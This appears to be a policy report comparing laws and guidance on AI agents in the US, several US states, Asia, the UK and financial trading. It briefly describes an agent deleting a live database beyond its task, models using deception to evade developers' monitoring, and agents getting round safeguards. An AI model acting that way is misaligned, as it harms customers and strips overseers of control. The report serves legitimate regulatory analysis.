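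Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has revised the version that she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, but the July text indicates the scale of harm they had in mind. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defined a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. A wrongly refused claim for 4,000 euros falls far below that threshold. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, said that the bill focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models".

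Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to check models.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, followed by a discussion draft. Rep. Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes duties on "frontier labs" to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. (One of Warner's bills is also called the SAFE AI Act, but it concerns AI-generated sexual images.)

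Two provisions of the discussion draft are relevant to agents. The first would let a federal testing centre require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, so the provision concerns agents that work inside AI laboratories. The second would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If the insurer's agent sent a customer's medical records to a stranger, the customer might have a claim against the model's developer. This provision would cover agents in ordinary business use, but it would not require the insurer to keep a log. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

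### The White House Accord

The largest developers have meanwhile accepted outside audits without legislation. On 29 September 2026 they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before they know the standards.

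The audits could reveal whether a developer tests its models properly before selling them to companies that build agents. They do not cover the insurer that uses such an agent. A developer that withdrew from the Accord would break a promise but would not violate a statute. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups warned Senate leaders about relying on earlier voluntary commitments, which "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

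### Colorado's rights after an automated decision

Colorado has gone further than Congress. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to manage the risks of "high-risk" systems, a term also used in the EU AI Act. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

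The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when the output of automated technology "materially influences" a "consequential decision" about a person. Consequential decisions are those about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act therefore still applies when an employee makes the final decision but relies on the software's score.

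Suppose an insurer in Colorado uses its agent to reject job applications. The insurer must first give applicants a clear notice. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the insurer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and which types and sources of personal data it used.

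That description need not explain why the applicant was rejected. A truthful letter could state that software ranked the applications and a recruiter interviewed the top 20, without explaining why this applicant ranked 300th. The 2024 act was more demanding because it required the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision. The insurer may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it has done so. Colorado's attorney general must issue detailed rules by 1 January 2027, which could make the description more informative.

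A rejected applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines unusually well. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, the training to do the review and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. They must consider the relevant primary evidence, such as the CV, and must not "default to the system output".

But the right exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An insurer that has rejected 480 of 500 applicants might use that phrase to argue that it can't afford to review all the rejections. The 2024 act required human review on appeal if it was technically feasible, which is harder for a company to avoid. Both acts provide for human review only after a rejection, so neither requires anyone to supervise the agent while it works.

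The insurer must keep records for at least three years after each decision, compared with the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. But that duty covers records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and its examples are version numbers, lists of software changes and notes of measures to reduce harm. An insurer could probably comply by keeping its notices, its letters and the agent's version number. It may not have to keep a record of each tool call, and without one the reviewer may be unable to tell where the agent went wrong.

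The new act also drops most of the preventive duties. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, it focuses on disclosure and individual rights, whereas the 2024 act required risk management and impact assessments, which businesses had criticised. The 2024 act would also have required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent discrimination. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, but the new act does not require companies to look for it in advance.

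Colorado's new act treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing state law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. If such an insurer refuses the home insurance claim for water damage, the customer gains no right to notice or human review from the act, even though Colorado's list, unlike the EU AI Act's, expressly includes "claims adjudication". The exemption does not extend to hiring, so rejected job applicants keep their rights under the act.

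Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, a company will generally have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the attorney general will probably depend on complaints, and applicants who receive a vague letter may not know they have a reason to complain.

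### California's rules on decisions, workers and developers

California regulates automated decisions through privacy law. Its privacy agency's rules apply to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and the main duties begin on 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. They do not cover insurance, so a refused home insurance claim falls outside them too.

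A business must notify people before it uses the technology for such a decision and, in many cases, let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Some hiring systems are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if the business has checked them for accuracy and discrimination. People can ask how the system processed their information and how the business used the output, which comes closer to a right to an explanation than Colorado's description of the technology's role.

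However, the rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by giving the decision to someone who understands the output, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Human oversight therefore exempts a business from the other duties, whereas under the EU AI Act, adding a reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. This gives businesses a reason to involve a person, but the applicant then loses the right to an explanation. The applicant's protection then depends largely on whether the recruiter analyses each application or only clicks "approve".

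Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have separately required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the data the systems use and the results they produce. For an agent that screens job applicants, this probably covers the scores and rejections, but it is less clear whether it covers every intermediate tool call.

California's Senate Bill 947 would require human oversight of automated decisions at work. It follows SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Even if SB 947 has passed, it does not bind employers today, because an ordinary California statute passed in 2026 cannot take effect before 1 January 2027.

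California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers. All of them must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state and respect whistleblower protections. The largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that reportable incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. SB 53 does not require a business to oversee the agents it uses. It mentions a lack of "meaningful human oversight" only in defining which catastrophes it covers, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own.

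### When an agent deletes a database

The laws in Colorado and California protect people from unfair decisions, and their duties begin with a decision about a person. Much of what agents do involves no such decision. Suppose a software company asks an agent to remove old test data, and the agent instead deletes the live database that holds its customers' orders, leaving hundreds of small shops unable to fill their orders for a week.

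Colorado's act would not apply, because the agent has not decided whether anyone gets a job, a loan or another listed benefit. The act also excludes technology used for system reliability, and routine "workflow management" that does not influence such decisions. For much the same reason, California's privacy rules do not apply, and SB 53 covers losses of more than a billion dollars. The shops could still sue, and California's AB 316 limits a defendant's ability to blame the AI. But neither state's AI law requires the software company to keep a log that would show what happened.

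The AI AGENT Act is different because it would require records of actions of any kind. If a consumer's agent deleted ten years of photographs from a large social media platform, the bill would require a record, even though no one had made a decision about the consumer. But the bill would not cover the software company's agent, because that agent works for a business on the business's own systems. The company has good reasons of its own to keep logs and backups, but they are weaker when most of the loss falls on customers, who usually cannot check before signing up whether the company keeps either.

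### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Which of the four duties it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Bill in the Senate | Consumer agents on large platforms, and their providers | Logging, with access for the user; some auditability through the FTC and technical standards; no human approval, though users can revoke authority |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Frontier developers | Auditability of developers, through independent verification |
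| MONITOR Act | Bill in the Senate | Developers of advanced models | Auditability of models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Auditability, through government evaluators; possible human oversight of work inside AI companies |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No one by law; six companies have agreed to hire auditors | Auditability of developers, by promise only |
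| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted; duties start on 1 January 2027 | Developers and business users of technology that influences consequential decisions, with exceptions | Human review after a decision; limited explanation; records of compliance, but no log of each run |
| California privacy rules | Adopted; main duties start on 1 January 2027 | Larger or data-heavy businesses that automate significant decisions | Explanation on request; human appeal as one alternative to an opt-out |
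| California employment rules | In force since October 2025 | Employers | Four-year retention of decision data, which is part of logging |
| California SB 947 | Bill from the 2026 session; no duty in force | Employers | Human oversight |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Public reports and incident reporting, which give limited auditability; none of the four duties for an agent in business use |

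## What have other countries put into law, and what have they left to guidance?

South Korea and Vietnam have passed general AI laws that cover human oversight and documentation. China regulates networks, algorithms and personal data separately, and in 2026 it added a policy document on agents. The United Kingdom relies mainly on data protection law, and Singapore and Japan rely mainly on guidance. In South Korea, China and the UK, the clearest duties on a home insurer whose agent refuses a claim come from general data protection statutes, so a country with an AI law does not necessarily demand more of that insurer.

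### South Korea's duties for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took full effect on 22 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that operates in a listed area and is likely to significantly affect, or pose a risk to, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The list, in CSET's translation of the statute, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes energy, drinking water, medical devices, school assessment and evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". The list does not name insurance, but "such as" leaves room for it. A company unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide.

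Article 34 of the act contains versions of three of the four duties.

| Duty | What the company must do for high-impact AI | What the act does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Assign people to manage and supervise the system, and publish their names and contact details | Approval before any particular action |
| Explainability | Prepare and carry out a plan for explaining results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as technically feasible | Reasons for each person the system affects |
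| Documentation, which supports auditability | Keep documents that verify these measures for five years | A log of each run |

South Korea's supervision duty is fairly concrete. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, companies must define when and how people can intervene, provide ways to interrupt the system and undo its actions, schedule inspections and train staff. Publishing a supervisor's name also gives outsiders someone to contact, which the EU AI Act's oversight article does not do.

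The penalties are small. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the ministry can order a company to correct a breach of Article 34. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. The same maximum applies to a company that fails to tell users in advance that a service runs on high-impact or generative AI.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it will generally neither investigate nor fine companies. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The duties already apply, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law, but it is unlikely to face a penalty before 2027.

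The act has separate safety duties for developers of very large models. They apply only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the system uses state-of-the-art technology and could have broad and significant effects. The computation threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and in early 2026 no Korean model had reached it.

### Whom the Korean act protects

The ministry's guidelines narrow the act considerably. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, reports that the guidelines count hiring as high-impact only if it is fully automated. The insurer's agent would qualify if it rejected job applicants on its own, but probably not if a recruiter took part in each decision. The guidelines include some loan reviews but do not list insurance claims. The ministry has said that few systems other than highly automated cars currently qualify.

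The guidelines also change who has to comply. The act binds "AI business operators", which are companies that develop AI and companies that use it to provide products or services. The ministry interprets the second group as companies that supply AI products or services to others. A business that buys an agent for its own work is a "user", which the act protects. Shin & Kim's summary instead calls the second group "deployers", which suggests that it includes the insurer.

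Park illustrates the consequences with a company that buys recruitment software. Under the EU AI Act, the company is a deployer with duties that protect job applicants. Under the Korean guidelines, the software developer must protect the company, while the applicants are "affected persons" and get almost no protection. The Korean act tells companies to "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's fundamental rights, but sets no penalty if they don't.

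The home insurer is in the same position as the recruiting company. It is a user if it buys the claims agent, and it also falls outside the ministry's definition if it builds one for internal use. It might have duties if it gave customers a chatbot for making claims, because it would then be offering them an AI service. In that case, it would have to tell customers that the service uses generative AI, unless this was obvious.

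Park objects that this arrangement gives developers duties they cannot perform. The guidelines expect a developer to monitor a system and collect feedback while another company uses it, even if the developer has no contact with the people affected. He would make deployers responsible for human approval of decisions about people's rights, and developers responsible for emergency intervention in systems that affect physical safety. This division makes sense for the hiring agent, because the recruiter can reopen an application and the software company usually cannot. But when an agent can delete files or move money, both companies may need a way to stop a run.

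Park also argues that the statute's wording fits deployers better than the ministry's reading does, and that the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a Korean insurer cannot be sure that it has no duties. Park sits on the presidential council on AI strategy, which has told the ministry to amend the act to protect affected persons and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. The ministry has formed a task force, but Park doubts that it will adopt every proposal.

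In the meantime, a refused customer can get more from Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. Since March 2024, people have been able to ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations, and in some circumstances to refuse the decision. The Act binds the insurer directly because these rights depend on who handles the customer's data rather than who supplies the AI.

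### China's binding rules

China has no general AI statute, and Park thinks one is unlikely to pass soon. Its regulators have instead issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors.

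China's main logging duty, in its Cybersecurity Law, is older than any of these. It requires network operators, a category that includes most businesses with networked systems, to keep network logs for at least six months. It therefore applies to an insurer whether or not its agent is high-risk. But the required logs cover how the network runs and security incidents, so an insurer could comply and still have no usable record of the agent's 40 tool calls. For example, a network log might show that the agent contacted the fraud-score company at 10:42 but not what score came back.

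China's Personal Information Protection Law is more useful to the customer. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, that person can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The business must assess the effects on personal data before it starts using automated decision-making, and must keep the assessment and a record of its processing for at least three years. Refusing a claim partly because of a fraud score would probably count as an automated decision. Fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

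The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to online services that rank, select or recommend content, or use algorithms to allocate work such as deliveries. Providers must tell users about the algorithm and let them turn off personalised recommendations. A shopping agent that ranks products for its owner could easily fall under these rules, but an agent in an insurer's claims department probably does not.

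### China's measures on agents

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued implementation opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as guidelines to encourage the orderly growth of agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates their definition of agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Neither the EU act nor the Korean act has such a definition.

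The opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. The user should always know what the agent is doing and keep the final say. By making these boundaries binding, regulators could settle which of the 40 calls a person must see. For example, the agent might look up a policy alone, need authorisation to send the customer's photographs to another company, and leave any refusal to an employee.

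But the user of the claims agent is presumably the insurer. Giving the insurer the final say protects the insurer from an agent that exceeds its instructions, but does little for a customer whose claim the insurer is willing to refuse. The Korean guidelines have the same weakness. The principle works better for a personal shopping agent, whose user is also the person who loses money if the agent makes a mistake.

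The opinions tell authorities to "explore" blockchain and related technologies to make agents' actions in important uses verifiable and traceable. A blockchain can make later changes to a record easy to detect, but it cannot show that the original entry was complete. The opinions do not specify what to record or how long to keep records.

Supervision would depend on how an agent is used. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents, and could require them to file details with the authorities, test their products and recall faulty ones. For office work and entertainment, regulators would rely more on self-assessment and industry rules. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) counts 19 priority scenarios in the opinions, including banking and finance, so regulators might well put insurance in the stricter group. An insurer cannot yet tell from the opinions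 alone what it would have to do in that case.

The opinions are best understood as a plan for future rules. They set no penalties and mostly list work for authorities and industry bodies, using verbs such as "explore", "improve" and "encourage". Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". In September, the government also issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which also consists of principles. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discusses the framework's treatment of agents.

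On 15 July 2026, China began regulating AI services that imitate human traits for sustained emotional interaction, and these binding rules affected some products called agents. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would disable customised agents in Doubao and Qwen by that date, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). These agents were mostly characters for users to talk to, not programs that close files or send payments. The rules exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants, so they would not cover the claims agent.

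Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported that the China Internet Association released a pact on personal data and agents in July, with Baidu among the participants. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader convention. Its eight commitments, listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), include better internal oversight and user protection, alongside commercial aims such as faster adoption of agents in manufacturing. Customers cannot enforce these promises, but companies may feel pressure to keep them because a research institute under the industry ministry led the convention.

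### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the EU AI Act, it has a high-risk category. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documents and activity logs, and must design the systems so that people can supervise and intervene. As written, the law comes closer than the Korean act to requiring a record of what an agent did.

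The government's list of high-risk systems determines whether the home insurer owes or benefits from any of these duties. Health care, education and finance systems in use before March 2026 have an extra 18 months to comply, and other systems in use before then have an extra 12. An insurer that started using its agent in February 2026 might have until September 2027, even if the agent were high-risk.

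### The United Kingdom's safeguards for automated decisions

The UK has no general AI statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's rules on automated decisions, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the act does not expressly address agents. The act's definitions still cover many decisions made by agents, because they depend on how a decision affects a person rather than on the technology used.

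The safeguards apply to a "significant decision" that a business takes with "no meaningful human involvement". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing to pay for water damage under an insurance contract would probably qualify. The insurer must then have measures that:

- give the customer information about the decision;
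- let the customer make representations about it;
- let the customer obtain human intervention from the insurer; and
- let the customer contest the decision.

All of this can happen after the refusal letter has gone out. The act also made it easier to automate the decision. Previously, a business needed the person's consent, a contract that made the automated decision necessary or specific legal authority. Now it can use nearly any ordinary legal ground for processing personal data. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as medical records, so a business would face more obstacles in using an agent to decide health insurance claims than in using one to assess photographs of a wet floor.

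The safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. An employee who reads the file and could approve the claim is meaningfully involved, so the safeguards do not apply. If the employee instead approves 200 refusals an hour, the insurer will find it hard to argue that this involvement was meaningful. The act does little to define meaningful involvement, except to require a business to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can clarify the term through regulations.

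The act does not require the insurer to log tool calls. However, UK data protection law requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and an insurer without records would struggle to show that an employee really considered a claim. The insurer therefore has a reason to keep a log, but can largely decide what to record.

Data protection law can also apply when an agent makes no decision about anyone. If the software company's agent deleted a live database of customers' orders, the accidental loss of personal data would be a breach. The company would have to document what happened, the effects and the remedy. It would also have to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. These rules would not apply if the database contained no personal data.

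### The Information Commissioner turns to agents

In January, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, published a report on AI agents. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the risks it identified, including that companies might define an agent's purposes too broadly, that agents might use more personal data than a task needs, and that the systems' complexity might make it harder for people to exercise their rights. In February, the Commissioner, John Edwards, was still describing agents as an upcoming problem, according to Hersey's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner* (2026).

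On 8 October the ICO announced that it had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, and it opened a call for evidence. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Heaton adds that, for ordinary businesses, responsibility for personal data rests with the business using the agent and mostly not with the company that built it. The Korean ministry takes nearly the opposite approach.

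The ICO also announced commitments from ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These mainly cover how the companies explain their use of personal data in training and how people can exercise their rights. The commitments do not require anyone to supervise an agent or record its actions.

The ICO's call for evidence closed on 20 November. Its six themes included security, logging and who counts as the "controller", the organisation legally responsible for the data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The detailed requests went further than any UK statute. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes; six-part identifiers for agents; and session isolation, which keeps information from one session out of another. The ICO asked companies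 for evidence about these measures but did not order companies to adopt them.

The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO was still preparing in early December. The ICO's *Next steps* confirms that the code will have implications for agents. Breaking a statutory data protection code does not in itself make a company liable, but courts and the ICO must take the code into account where it is relevant. If the code recommended tamper-evident logs, an insurer could choose another method, but would need a good explanation for having no reliable record.

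The code cannot create a general duty to supervise agents, because it has to stay within data protection law. Parliament would have to legislate to cover an agent that damages a business without using anyone's personal data. The UK government is separately examining whether data protection law suits AI. Its call for evidence, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies*, acknowledges that new supply chains may test how the existing rules work in practice.

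### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is more specific about agents than most of the binding laws. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also recommends that companies require human approval at important checkpoints and be able to trace an agent's actions. A company that followed this advice for the claims agent would have a supervisor approve refusals and keep a record of what led to each one. HKU calls Singapore's approach "bottom-up", in contrast to China's top-down choice of priority sectors.

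The framework is only guidance, but Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act would let the customer ask how the insurer had used their personal data in the previous year. The Act does not give them a right to human review of an automated refusal.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a binding statute, but it does not require businesses to assign a supervisor, keep a log or explain a decision. Park describes it as a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Under the act, the government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise businesses, which are expected to cooperate with public policy.

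### The home insurance claim in six countries

None of the six countries clearly requires the home insurer to have a person approve the refusal before it sends the letter. In the table, "nothing specific" means that no provision on AI or automated decisions clearly applies to the insurer, though ordinary insurance and contract law still applies.

| Country | What the insurer must do when its agent refuses the claim | What happens if it does nothing |
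|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Nothing specific under the AI Basic Act, on the ministry's reading; explain a fully automated decision on request under data protection law | No AI Basic Act penalty on that reading; the privacy regulator can act |
| China | Keep network logs for six months; assess the use of personal data beforehand; probably explain the refusal on request | Orders to correct the breach, and large fines in serious cases |
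| Vietnam | Nothing specific under the high-risk rules unless the government lists this use | No penalty under those rules unless the government lists this use |
| United Kingdom | Give information, hear the customer's case and provide human intervention and a way to contest the refusal, if no person was meaningfully involved | The ICO can order compliance and fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the customer can also sue |
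| Singapore | Nothing specific under the agent framework; tell the customer on request how it used their data | No penalty for ignoring the framework; the privacy regulator can enforce the access request |
| Japan | Nothing specific under the AI Promotion Act | No penalty under the act, though the government can offer guidance |

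## How do finance, aviation and road transport regulate automated systems?

Brokers, airlines and carmakers automated their work long before insurers could give claims to AI agents. Binding rules in all three industries now specify what the operator must record and, in most cases, who must be able to stop the system. Trading is the closest comparison because a trading program, like an AI agent, sends other companies' computers instructions that take effect at once.

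### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, received 212 small orders from retail investors. Its software malfunctioned and made more than 4 million trades over the next 45 minutes while processing them. This left Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

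The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against Knight without the firm admitting or denying the findings. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The code split a large order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest the old code.

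In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch for the old function. A technician copied the software to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work. When orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server, they activated the old code, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails naming the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and exceeding it did not stop the orders. The technology team then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working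 correctly, which activated the old code there too.

People were therefore watching the system throughout, and one of their attempts to fix it made the problem worse. They had no automatic limit to stop the router and no instructions on when to disconnect it. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

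### The US market access rule

Knight broke a rule that was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that give customers this access. A broker's controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, its price or size looks wrong, or it appears to duplicate another order. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

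The rule lets the broker decide how high to set the limits and doesn't require a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at 1,500 trades a second. People oversee the software mainly by setting the limits, responding when it reaches them and taking responsibility for the result.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. The SEC found that Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself failed. Later that year, Knight lost nearly 7.5 million dollars because one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not check its other systems for similar ones. Its chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that it complied.

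In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay 12 million dollars in the agency's first case under the rule. Knight's trading loss was 38 times as large, which gave the firm a far stronger reason than the fine to avoid such a failure. By contrast, an insurer whose agent wrongly refuses a claim for 4,000 euros keeps the money unless the customer objects.

US brokers must record the terms and time of each order and generally keep those records for three years. Under the market access rule, they must also keep a written description of their controls, so that examiners can compare it with what the systems do. Knight Capital's description was incomplete and partly inaccurate, and its staff spent considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls.

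### The EU rules on algorithmic trading

The EU rules specify the controls in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to check every order before sending it. The software must block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and limit the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. It must also count how often a trading strategy repeats, and after a set number of repetitions the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. At Knight's average rate, a limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped the router in about seven seconds.

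While the software is trading, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and supervisors and exchanges must be able to reach them at all times. The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It cannot cancel completed trades, so it would not have reversed the purchases Knight had already made.

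Firms that use high-frequency techniques must record each order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. The regulation prescribes 28 fields for each decision to trade, including price, quantity, time and a code for the person or algorithm responsible. All firms covered by the regulation must compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers. They must also record who made each material change to the software, who approved it and when. An investigator can use these records to identify the algorithm that sent an order, but the fields do not include the reason for the order.

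A limit on orders is of little use if the trader can simply dismiss the warning. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth 58 million dollars but created an order for 444 billion. The bank's controls blocked 255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, most of which were visible only by scrolling, and the rest of the order went to a trading algorithm, which sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators later fined the bank 61.6 million pounds.

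European supervisors examined firms' controls after the crash. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA), reports that most firms had checks in place but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". ESMA considers "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, to be mandatory. It considers "soft blocks", which warn the trader and can be dismissed, a useful addition. It also expects firms to compare the total of the small orders with the large order they were split from, to catch loops like the one at Knight.

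### What financial supervisors say about AI agents

ESMA's February briefing does not bind firms, and it covers AI in trading generally rather than agents specifically. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties, which take effect in December 2027, will therefore not apply to trading agents. But trading agents are already subject to stricter rules on limits and monitoring than the Act will impose on hiring agents.

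Having a trader approve every order does not exempt a firm from the algorithmic trading rules. According to ESMA, trading is still algorithmic if software chose the timing, price, quantity or another parameter of the order. By contrast, a business can avoid California's privacy rules on automated decisions by giving the final decision to a sufficiently informed employee.

ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, a problem that also troubles lawyers applying the AI Act to agents. It considers it good practice for firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component. It says that trading systems "should be explainable", because firms' compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of them. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that firms should take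 account of signals from generative AI and other less predictable technology when they set their limits. ESMA expects a firm that buys its algorithm from another company to be able to suspend trading without that company's consent.

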